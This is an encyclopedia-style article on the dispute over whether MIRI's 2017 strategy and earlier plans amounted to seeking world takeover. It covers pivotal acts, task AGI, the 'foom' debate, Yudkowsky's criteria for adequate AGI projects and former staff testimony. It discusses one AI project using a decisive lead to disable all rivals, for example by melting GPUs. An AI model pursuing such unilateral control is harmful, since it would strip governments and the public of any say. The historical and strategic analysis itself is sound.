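# Did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute Seek to Take Over the World? The Dispute over Its 2017 Strategy and Its Dealings with AGI Projects

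## MIRI and the plans in dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. For much of its history, its leading figures thought the world's best chance was for one careful group to build a very powerful AI before any careless group could, and to use it to remove the danger posed by the others. Former staff, allies and critics disagree about whether this was a plan to take over the world or advice to whoever was going to build such a machine anyway. They also disagree about whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself, and whether it quietly helped particular AI projects.

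In 2017 MIRI published an outline of how a careful project might use a limited AI to end the danger from all others. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its research private. No single scandal started the argument over MIRI's plans, but people cited both the outline and the announcement as evidence in later disputes, most fully in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

Wei Dai (2025) wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the most central of the old debates was whether MIRI's plan, "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world", was a good one. Dai had been arguing against the institute's plans since 2004. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected that this description did not match what he had seen while spending hours a week with MIRI's researchers for roughly a decade. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, replied that the institute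 had at the very least advised others to think seriously about using AI in that way. Dai then changed the phrase to "world-altering".

The dispute has lasted partly because it mixes the question of what MIRI's staff wanted somebody to do with the question of what they meant to do themselves. They wrote a good deal in public about the first, but the second is harder to establish because much of the work from the years that matter most is private. The suspicion also predates the 2017 documents. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the institute ignored the importance of politics in creating safe AI. A mailing-list reply by Yudkowsky (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, preserves the criticism.

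### From building an AI to campaigning for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on its tax form until 2007 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Nate Soares was executive director from 2015 until he became president in 2023. The dispute mostly concerns the intentions of Yudkowsky and Soares.

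The institute's aims changed several times:

- 2000 to about 2003: The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality with it. Yudkowsky came to think this was simply wrong, and the goal became an AI that would be safe by design.
- About 2003 to 2012: Building such an AI remained the aim, though much of the visible activity went into gathering people who cared about the problem, through annual conferences and the LessWrong forum.
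- 2013: The institute, by now under its present name, gave up most of its outreach for mathematical research on how an AI could reason and choose reliably.
- 2017: It began hiring software engineers to try new research ideas in working code. From 2018 it kept this research private by default.
- Late 2020: It started to scale the research back.
- 2023: It turned to policy and public communication, with the object of an international halt.

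In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) put that year's budget at about $1.9 million and hoped to hire around ten researchers and engineers over two years. A group with such modest resources could have had power over the world only through the technology itself.

MIRI (2024) explained the last change of aim in a year-end review of its position. It wrote that for most of its 24 years it had worked on how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It had concluded that this research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI, and it had made informing politicians and the public its main work.

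MIRI, which critics accuse of having wanted to build a world-changing AI, now asks everyone to stop trying to build one. In explaining the change, it cited pessimism about the technical research and did not withdraw its earlier idea that one trustworthy project might rightly have acted for everybody if that research had gone better. The change of mission therefore does little to settle the argument about 2017.

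### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A system that could do the work of a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer, and learn another profession as readily, would qualify, but a chess program does not, however well it plays.

An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its designers intend and what is good for people. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave an example of how this can fail. Designers train an AI to make humans smile, but it acquires a goal that any smile-shaped object satisfies, so it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

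"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early name for a self-improving AI built to be lastingly good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out to describe the design features that would make such an AI benevolent. Making that benevolence last is difficult because an AI that rewrites its own program may alter its goals without anyone noticing. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he therefore asked for a design that could change itself a billion times in succession and still guarantee the values it began with.

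That left open which values to give it. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning that the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, but only to the extent that people's improved wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote up these ideas, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because your friend would have asked for that knowing what you know. Across all of humanity, there would presumably be almost universal opposition to an AI that turns people into paperclips and no agreement about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the former and let people choose their own toppings.

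CEV also had a political purpose. If the AI's goals came from everyone, its programmers would be less tempted to seize the future for themselves. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky defended the goal as fair, insisting that "the good guys" do not write their personal values into a Friendly AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied under the post that many people would still see the attempt "as an act of war against them". He objected that nobody had asked the people who would have to live under that goal.

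A sovereign AI acts on its own judgment over the whole long-term future. An example is an AI running on CEV, which would take no orders, work out what was best in the long run and do it. A task AGI is a powerful AI limited to specific tasks that its operators choose. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gave the example of an order to paint all cars pink. A safe task AGI would paint the cars and stop, rather than fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

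By 2016 MIRI had come to prefer a task AGI as a first target. Yudkowsky wrote in March of that year that the institute and related organisations had "recently" grown more interested in it, and Eli Tyre, commenting on Dai's post, remembered a deliberate switch at about that time, though without being sure of the date. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the reasons. Such a system could ask its operators about unclear orders, and its builders could try to limit its abilities to what the job needed. They would have to convey only what it means to do one job safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, whereas a sovereign needs an adequate account of everything that people value. The hope was to reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". CEV would be left for a project's second AI, once the immediate danger had passed.

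The same Arbital entry warns that a sovereign's makers are tempted to misuse it mainly while they are building it, but a task AGI's operators are tempted for as long as they use it, because it does what they tell it. This bears on the later dispute because the task AGI, which MIRI thought was safer as engineering, depended more on the character of the people in charge.

MIRI intended a task AGI to perform a pivotal act, a single action large enough to change humanity's prospects for the better. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires that the action make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer fails this test, and so does making a billion dollars on the stock market, since the race to build dangerous AI would continue as before. One action that passes is copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they could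 do nearly two centuries of work on alignment in a week. Another, which caused the dispute, is preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. An AI that can do this has some control over every laboratory and government in the world, or at least over what they can do with their computers.

### Why the first AGI might give a decisive lead

These plans assume that the first capable AGI would be far ahead of the second. If several projects built one within months of each other and stayed roughly level, none could stop the rest, and there would be little point in asking which project deserved the power.

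Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting a large lead in a debate with Hanson in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky argued that designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI good enough at it could improve its own design. Each improved version would be better at finding the next improvement, and this would continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware.

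Yudkowsky considered the speed of the jump by comparing human time with computer time. A processor running at two billion steps a second gets through about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He regarded the range from a week to a century as narrow on that scale, and thought that the jump, if it came at all, would probably look fast to a human observer. The argument would still hold if the jump took two years.

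If the jump takes place inside one project, a rival that started slightly behind will end up too far behind to catch up. Nobody then gets a second attempt if the leading AI is misaligned, while an aligned one gives its operators, or the goals they set for it, an advantage that no one can challenge. Taylor, commenting on Dai's post, recalled that people at MIRI expected a gap so wide that a deliberately limited AGI, much less efficient than it could have been, would still be enough for a pivotal act, and added that this "goes along with massive power concentration".

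Hanson doubted that a small team could get so far ahead. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a firm called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can "take over the world". The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that the leaders of the transitions to farming and industry gained less over their rivals than the winners of earlier transitions had, because information leaked to everyone else.

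Yudkowsky's counterexample was the human brain, which made one species dominant over the others. He thought Engelbart's tools did too little to help his team build better tools. Neither case settles much. Engelbart's tools still needed human designers at every stage, so their failure to produce runaway improvement is weak evidence about an AI that replaces the designers. Humanity's rise is also a weak guide to competition between laboratories, which can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

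The two also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson remarked that if the jump took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

By 2016 Yudkowsky was stating the premise more cautiously, as a real possibility that AIs would gain ability very rapidly, come to differ very widely in ability, or both. He accepted that a deliberate effort might prevent this. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that he disagreed "at least in spirit" and thought Hanson had won the earlier debate. If Caplan and Hanson were right, no project could have used its AGI as MIRI imagined. The plan would then have been unworkable, but that would not make it innocent, because people can seek power they could never get.

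MIRI's leaders took the premise seriously, but accounts differ on what they intended. The most hostile account is that MIRI sought decisive power over the world's future, for itself or for a project close to it. MIRI's defenders answer that it drew up a plan for others to carry out. Rob Bensinger, who long handled MIRI's communications, distinguished the institute's own strategy from what it wanted some group in the world to do, and wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop". Other critics hold that good motives do not answer the charge, because the harm begins when any single project prepares to act for everyone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argued on similar grounds that an effort spread over many institutions would be safer, given how rival laboratories and militaries would behave towards an institution that planned to act alone.

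## What MIRI's 2017 strategy documents said

MIRI described its strategy in two public posts in 2017, an update in April and the fundraising appeal in December. In November, Yudkowsky also wrote a document, which MIRI kept private until 2022, on what an AGI project would need before anyone should trust it. Both sides of the later dispute have drawn on these texts, so it matters who was supposed to do what in them.

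### The April update

On 30 April 2017, MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner than before. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's laboratory DeepMind. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, and MIRI was struck that known techniques had been enough. Staff still thought it fairly likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, and they disagreed about the date.

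MIRI reasoned that if AGI was coming sooner, few new organisations would have time to enter the field and the existing ones would matter more, so it gave more weight to its relations with them. It had already cut back its general outreach to work more closely with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. It also moved its research towards ideas that would apply to an AGI built with something like present-day machine learning. MIRI planned to keep some of this research private until at least late 2017, because the work might help people build AGI faster. Soares expected fewer public results that year. He predicted a score of 2 out of 5 for progress on one line of mathematical research, which he had scored at 5 in both 2015 and 2016.

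MIRI also promised several essays on its view of the strategic situation, which it hoped to use as a starting point for discussion with laboratories and funders. One was to be on "Practical goals and guidelines for AGI projects". This is some evidence that MIRI saw itself as an adviser, because an organization that expected to build AGI itself would have had less reason to write guidelines for others. The evidence is not strong, since MIRI was also hiring engineers and had just announced that part of its research would be secret.

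### The chain of steps in the December appeal

In December MIRI came much closer to setting out a complete plan. It began from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something that people could do at once. The list therefore runs backwards in time:

1. Good long-run outcomes. Humanity works out what the best possible future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much about that future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to fix one idea of it would make catastrophic mistakes.
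2. A stable period. The "relevant actors" take the time to gain the knowledge and judgement for such decisions, and perhaps to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI. MIRI did not say who these actors were.
3. An end to the acute risk period. Somebody, again unnamed, removes the danger that an AGI project will cause a catastrophe. This has to come before the large decisions, because MIRI expected irreversible choices under time pressure to turn out very badly.
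4. A risk-mitigating technology. The same actors use some new technology to end the danger. MIRI thought several were plausible and named none.
5. Task AGI. An AGI project uses its system to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", which yields the technology. The project could be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.
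6. Minimal aligned AGI. The project's developers give their system only the abilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because every further ability makes alignment harder.
7. A strategically adequate project. The developers have a long enough lead over their rivals to spend a good deal of time on safety, and they understand in depth how their system works.
8. Designs that people can align. Leading AGI researchers and developers steer early work towards approaches that are relatively easy to understand and align.

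MIRI claimed a role only in the last of these. It did research "to intervene on 8 from various angles", for example by looking for holes in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making. It hoped to share what it learned with developers, but they would choose the designs. It left other people to build the AGI, use it and govern the period afterwards. It wrote that it did not believe any existing project met all its conditions, though it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold".

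MIRI could still think its work important despite being a small theoretical group, because it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least "without long, multi-year delays". A project that discovered late that its design was unsafe would have to start again while its rivals caught up. Researchers who told builders early which designs to avoid might therefore decide the outcome, even if they never built a large system themselves.

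MIRI presented the chain as the most plausible explanation of a good outcome if one occurs, not as a prediction. It acknowledged in a footnote that less likely routes also deserved some of the world's effort. In April MIRI had pointed readers to a paper that compares such routes, *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey 2015). The paper found that four kinds of strategy could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an "AI-empowered project", or some other decisive technological advantage. MIRI used Dewey's phrase "AI-empowered project" for the route it preferred. It therefore knew of international coordination as an alternative, but in December it gave no reasons for preferring a project. The two could overlap, since the project might itself be a multinational collaboration.

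MIRI's standard for understanding a system in depth required developers to be able to account for all of the AGI's important computation, much as the makers of secure software structure a program so that an expert can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. Developers had to state every assumption on which the system's safety depended, check that it held, and refuse any change that would leave them unable to explain what some part of the system was doing. Developers who made a system larger and saw it perform better, but could not say why, would not meet this standard.

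The word "minimal" caused enough confusion that MIRI added a note explaining that it meant an AGI with as few abilities as possible, not one with as little alignment as possible. Bensinger later described how much alignment would be enough in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), the document that MIRI had kept private. He said operators should be able to tell the AGI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and have it do this safely. The task requires very advanced technology but little knowledge of what people value. Bensinger thought that the work needed to end the danger was about as hard as this, and that CEV was far harder.

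Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the limited task was easier. She argued that an agent's goals are a natural concept that may have a short mathematical description, whereas an order to do something "without undesirable side effects" hides much complexity. Bensinger accepted that she might be right about the difficulty, but replied that nobody could get CEV running in the few months or years between the first AGI and the first disaster, so a project would need a limited system to buy time.

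Bensinger hoped to contain side effects by building an AGI that thinks only about one small volume of space. John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that a system building nanotechnology in a cubic metre and ignoring everything outside it might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in a system as intelligent as physics allows, but said he meant one only slightly beyond human ability. None of them had a method for building such a system. If Kosoy was right, a task AGI lacks the main advantage that had led MIRI to prefer it.

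### Turchin's map and Bensinger's correction

On 12 December 2017, less than two weeks after the appeal, Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, posted *The map of "Levels of defence" in AI safety*. He took the idea from nuclear engineering, where several independent barriers stand between a fault and a disaster. In 1961 a nuclear bomb accidentally fell on the United States, and by his account only the last of its four safeguards held.

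Turchin arranged proposals for AI safety as a series of such barriers and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed. He expected alignment, the first barrier, to give by far the most protection, because a self-improving AI would be stronger each time it broke through another barrier. He used yellow for the boxes that he understood to be part of MIRI's plan.

Bensinger replied that these boxes "look mostly wrong to me at a glance" and referred Turchin to the December appeal. He asked Turchin to separate MIRI's organisational strategy (its own work) from its strategic outlook (what it hoped some group would do), and wrote that MIRI "isn't an AGI shop". He added that some events could help without being anybody's strategy. An "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, would give people more time for safety work, he wrote, but he did not think anyone should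 focus on trying to cause one. Turchin accepted the correction and issued a new map that used different colours for MIRI's strategy and its outlook.

Turchin based part of the map on a paper he co-wrote, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), which sorts the ways a single AI might make the world safe. The paper shows why the colours mattered, because it lists "First AI is used to take over the world" separately from helping others to create a safe first AI. On Bensinger's account, MIRI's own work fell under helping others. The project at the centre of MIRI's outlook is harder to place, because it would use a decisive technical lead to end a danger that every other AGI project posed.

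Bensinger's distinction fits the December appeal. He drew it while correcting a diagram, well before the main arguments of 2021 and later, so it is less likely that he invented it as a defence. He repeated it later, when a reader asked when MIRI would publish the explanations it had promised. He answered that most of the outline described what humanity probably needed to do, not the institute's organisational plan. The distinction does not show what MIRI would have done if it had been able to build the AGI. It also does not make the outlook neutral, because an organisation that wants some group to act on everyone's behalf is taking a side on whether any group should.

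### What Yudkowsky required of a project

The December appeal named seven qualities of a strategically adequate project. Its leaders can be trusted with command and want to benefit everyone. It keeps its discoveries private ("research closure") and has "strong opsec", meaning operational security, or protection against theft and spying. It also has enough resources, puts a heavy emphasis on alignment, and employs people with security mindset. The list is worded the same way on MIRI's website and in the copy that MIRI (2017) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the website calls the project "operationally adequate" instead of "strategically adequate".

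MIRI promised to say more about these conditions, and Yudkowsky had already done so in his November document. He was complaining at the time that there was no good project for a well-meaning researcher to join, and the document was his informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked what one would look like. Bensinger published it on 30 May 2022 with little editing, explaining that MIRI's staff had wanted to release it for years but had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked.

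Yudkowsky treated security mindset and the emphasis on alignment as one quality, which left six. He described several levels of performance for each, starting with a "token" level that he considered far from good enough.

| Dimension | Token level | Adequate level |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the idea of aligning AGI, or wants one in every household, controls the project | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
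| Research closure | Staff can keep some discoveries from outsiders, at moderate cost to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff share information only with colleagues who need it |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves as dictators | Leaders commit themselves to something like CEV in the long run, and to doing humanity no harm in the meantime |
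| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI does not automatically do what its owner wants | A technical lead who has devised deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence in the organisation |
| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project can finish its work two years ahead of anyone else |

Yudkowsky used "command" to cover both legal and practical control of the project's code, including a running AGI. He thought the leading laboratories did badly on it. Larry Page, a founder of Google, seemed to him to expect AGI to be friendly by default. Elon Musk, then on the board of OpenAI, had apparently wanted in 2015 to give away the code even for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI fell short of the token level if Musk could sway the rest of the board.

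An adequate board would also not object if the technical leaders had measures ready to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI. The technical leaders could therefore restrain the board, the reverse of how most organisations work, and the main protection against the technical leaders was their own commitment to the common good.

Research closure and operational security were both meant to protect the project's lead over competitors. Yudkowsky expected safety work to take a long time, so a project whose discoveries reached its competitors would not have time to be careful. He wanted staff screened as they would be for a government security clearance, and guarded servers with no connection to outside networks. He thought military-grade security would be better in principle, but doubted that seeking it would help, because anyone able to supply that kind of force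 would be hard to trust with command of the project.

He took a similar view of state protection. He thought it would be excellent if the government of Iceland suddenly grasped the danger and offered a project its approval, but that trying to arrange this would probably make matters worse. He therefore treated governments mostly as possible thieves, and as protectors only in unusual circumstances.

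One commenter on the post objected that secrecy leads to groupthink, because each additional person who knows what a project is doing can warn it against a stupid mistake. Another pointed out that researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor. The groupthink objection matters more for the dispute over MIRI, because outsiders could hardly inspect a project that met Yudkowsky's standard of closure and would have to take its good intentions largely on trust.

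He considered alignment mindset the hardest of the six to obtain. It requires somebody with security mindset, the habit of asking for a positive reason to believe a system is safe instead of guarding only against the failures one has thought of. People without this habit, he argued, cannot reliably recognise it in others, just as someone with no eye for design cannot pick a good designer. A rich backer or a government that founded a new AGI project would therefore tend to put the wrong people in charge of safety. He concluded that, as the world stood in 2017, success more or less required "trusting me or Nate Soares", with a partial exception for Paul Christiano, a researcher pursuing a different approach to alignment.

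Yudkowsky also doubted that he could replace such people with written instructions. Some of the ideas in any written scheme would be wrong, so somebody would have to notice the deep problems "in advance of an actual blowup" and think of new solutions. He wanted to look for candidates among brilliant young computer security researchers as well as in machine learning, though he conceded that this might fail just as badly.

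The remark about trusting him or Soares is the most awkward passage in the 2017 documents for MIRI's defenders. It can mean that a project should take their advice on whom to appoint, or that one of them should be its technical lead. Either way, they would have great influence over a machine meant to solve the world's most urgent problem, a role well beyond research on alignable designs. Readers of the December appeal could not consider the remark because the document was still private.

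Yudkowsky's comments on resources are evidence for the other side. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for an adequate lead, and wrote that anyone else would have to overtake it, merge with it, or persuade its head, Demis Hassabis, to keep more of its research private. He expected OpenAI to reach only the token level. MIRI's budget was too small to compete on these terms, so any role he wanted for himself and Soares would almost certainly have been in someone else's project.

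### Who would choose, who would command, and what they would do

Yudkowsky gave tests for whether a project was adequate, but none of the documents names anyone to apply them, so in practice a project could judge itself. If two projects each believed they had passed, each would have reason to try to finish first and to regard the other as part of the danger. MIRI described no way to settle such a dispute, and it gave voters, legislatures and the rest of the field no part in the decision.

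The 2017 outline also left largely open what kind of organization would run the AGI. In 2022 comments, Bensinger acknowledged "serious risks and moral hazards" whether that was a government, a private actor or an intergovernmental collaboration. How much this matters depends on how long the stable period lasts. Bensinger thought it could last only a few calendar years if people could copy human minds into fast computers and let them do the thinking. He also imagined the AGI's operators holding a long and genuine debate with the rest of the world before anyone put CEV into effect. The 2017 outline includes no such debate and sets no point at which the operators must give up control.

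The December appeal describes the decisive act only as the use of a "risk-mitigating technology". Yudkowsky said a little more in 2022. He had a particular act in mind but would not name it, and used melting the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, as a stand-in of about the same power. He believed that any act strong enough to work would be politically unacceptable. The vagueness of the 2017 text seems to have been at least partly deliberate. Bensinger told the reader who asked about the missing explanations that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive", and that MIRI had failed many times to find wording it felt comfortable publishing.

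## The case that MIRI sought decisive power

The accusation that MIRI wanted decisive power for itself depends more on what came before the 2017 documents than on the documents themselves. For its first decade, the institute described building a world-changing AI as its own job. A former researcher later recalled talk between 2015 and 2017 of plans that would let a small group take over the world. Critics add that MIRI became vaguer over the years about who would build the AI but never renounced the idea that a trustworthy group may act for everyone.

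### Building the AI themselves

The founders stated on their tax form that their purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, which is hard to read as a plan to advise other people. By 2001 they also had a design, which Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* set out over more than 270 pages, with a glossary of about 45 pages. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote an early book on nanotechnology, credited the Singularity Institute (as MIRI was then called) with beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. He evidently saw the design as the organisation's work rather than Yudkowsky's alone.

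These documents show what the founders wanted, but they are poor evidence about later years. Eli Tyre, who has argued much of the case against MIRI in public comments, accepts that Yudkowsky has rejected everything he believed before about 2004, except where Yudkowsky has said otherwise.

In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote a page called *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer* for people who hoped to join his team. A seed AI is one that can improve its own design and so grow into a far more intelligent system. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017) quoted parts of the page in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* after a machine-learning researcher told him that a crank had clearly written it. Yudkowsky expected some of the work to be separable from the deep problems of AI, so that "any decent True Hacker" could do it, but warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses". He said the team, which had earlier tried to create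 its own language, Flare, would probably program in Java. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful". He explained that he had written much of the page to scare people away, since those he would eventually hire did not need to read it all.

Yudkowsky was 24 at the time, and the tone has embarrassed some of his allies. The page matters to the accusation because he was choosing programmers and a programming language, which an institute needs only if it means to build something. In 2017 Kaufman asked him whether he retracted the page or saw it as a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved past. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper. So he did not disown it, but his answer gives no reason to think he still held to the plan.

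In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky gave a reason for preferring a small team. Some strategies work only if most of the world cooperates, while others need just one group with enough talent and money. He thought the second kind was usually more plausible, because it is vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change. He also admitted that he was not very confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than raising human intelligence by other means. If a better method turned up, he wrote, "I may switch jobs". The remark counts against the claim that he was determined to build the AI at any cost, though it also shows that he saw building Friendly AI as his job.

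The most explicit statement comes from a recorded talk posted to Vimeo in 2011. Tyre, who found it and transcribed the relevant parts, did not know when it was filmed. In it, Yudkowsky says his task as a research fellow is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to "go and actually build one". He says the institute also wants to draw attention to the problem and encourage other people to work on it, but he gives its core reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

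Yudkowsky was speaking for the whole institute, and he explicitly named it as the builder. The recording is conclusive for some period ending no later than 2011, and defenders of MIRI who commented on Dai's post did not dispute it. One of them, who had come to the field through Yudkowsky's writing around that time, already believed there had been a plan to build a sovereign AI, and dated the plan to within three years of 2004.

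By 2013 the institute's leaders were less specific about who would build Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating it. Taylor found the sentence in 2025, and Dai added it to a footnote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, complaining that it now took a search to prove what every LessWrong reader had known twelve years earlier. Muehlhauser was reporting how Yudkowsky talked, which is not quite the same as stating the institute's policy. But a functional equivalent would be a group much like MIRI doing what MIRI would have done, so the substitution would hardly reassure an outsider who objected to a small private team building such a machine.

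The critics are right that MIRI meant to build the AI, but it is less clear that this amounted to seeking power in the usual sense. MIRI intended to build a sovereign AI running on CEV. The programmers would have had the enormous power of choosing the procedure that decided the world's future, but they would have used that power once and then given it up.

### The conversation of October 2013

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's work. He brought two researchers who advised him, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic). The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he did not really know what it was.

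Yudkowsky replied that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem of making AI friendly, and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". To do this, MIRI would gather people who could map the theoretical obstacles, and would raise the money to pay them.

Karnofsky suggested that MIRI aimed both to do useful work and to attract the right community of people. Yudkowsky guessed so, and said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the project that succeeded would need to have taken far more care from the beginning than any AI project then did, though it did not "necessarily, have to be in MIRI's basement". He added that the people MIRI was gathering were there mainly to do research, not to influence somebody else.

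Both sides can cite this evidence. Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of advising ordinary AI projects, and the word "necessarily" suggests that it was still natural to imagine the work being done in the basement. But he also acknowledged to a possible funder that another group might build the AI. This is a real change from the recorded talk, and it matches what Muehlhauser wrote the same year. "'Someone' is us" no longer fairly summarizes what Yudkowsky was saying after 2013.

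The rest of the discussion shows why Yudkowsky saw so little use in advice. Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system into his Friendly AI if Google had built it with statistical methods that nobody had designed with safety in mind, and it worked about as well as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions about how the AI should change itself. He was much more pessimistic about a large AI that somebody had already assembled from such parts. He thought a few of the parts might be worth saving, but doubted that anyone could impose a Friendly design on the whole.

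Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale. The more technical work safety researchers did, the later in a project other people could use it. Building safety in from the start required the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody had to persuade the builders before they began.

If Yudkowsky was right that safety has to be there from the start, the builders must care about it before they write any code, and in 2013 the people who did were mostly at MIRI or close to it. On Steinhardt's view, MIRI could have helped almost anyone. MIRI's 2017 appeal kept Yudkowsky's premise but proposed telling other developers early which designs to avoid. The premise alone therefore does not show that MIRI meant to be the builder, though it does explain why the idea kept coming up.

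Muehlhauser had his own reasons for moving MIRI towards technical research, including that it attracted more capable people than strategic research did and that universities took it more seriously. He also expected to learn some things about strategy only "from trying to build the systems", such as how many nearly friendly AIs would be worse than one that kills everybody. He said his reasons were spread over more possibilities than Yudkowsky's, so the two people then leading MIRI did not have quite the same plan.

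Karnofsky considered it one of the key questions whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, "rather than putting out public goods". He knew the institute well and had no wish to flatter it, and he treated this as a serious option that somebody ought to decide on. The idea of MIRI as a builder therefore predates the hostile readings that appeared after 2017.

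### Jessica Taylor's account

For the years just before and during 2017, the accusation relies on testimony. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described those years in a long post published in October 2021, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor 2021). CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that taught workshops on reasoning. Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, whose plan for saving the world included taking it over, prompted Taylor's post.

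MIRI also had a "world-saving plan" and was open about it, Taylor wrote. She recalled Soares often saying that people needed a plan to make the entire future go well. The plan would have to "backchain" from a world with no danger from AI, as MIRI's December 2017 appeal did. In Taylor's example of where this reasoning could lead, developers build a "genie" (a task AGI) that designs nanotechnology, which people use to copy a human mind into a computer. A small group that included the copied person could then take over the world.

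A later sentence in the post is more damaging, though commentators have paid it less attention. Taylor wrote that the staff's task was to create a formal theory of values, decisions and self-improvement that would help them "develop Friendly AI faster than the rest of the world combined" developed AGI. The leaders thought AGI would probably come in less than twenty years. MIRI's advantage was supposed to come partly from its people "actually trying" when others were not, and several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. If Taylor's description of the task is accurate, people at MIRI still thought they were in a race several years after the conversation with Karnofsky. However, she did not say who had described the task this way, and by then "Friendly AI" was the name of the older goal, which MIRI was giving up in favour of a task AGI.

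She also described how secretive MIRI became once its leaders expected AGI sooner. Many researchers worked on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Executives told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were to discuss their work with an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. MIRI made privacy its general policy in 2018.

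A group building an AGI in secret would need rules like these, but so would a group afraid of giving useful ideas to other people's AGI projects, which is the reason MIRI gave. The rules mainly limit what any witness can know. Neither Taylor nor most of the colleagues who might contradict her could see what most of the secret projects were for.

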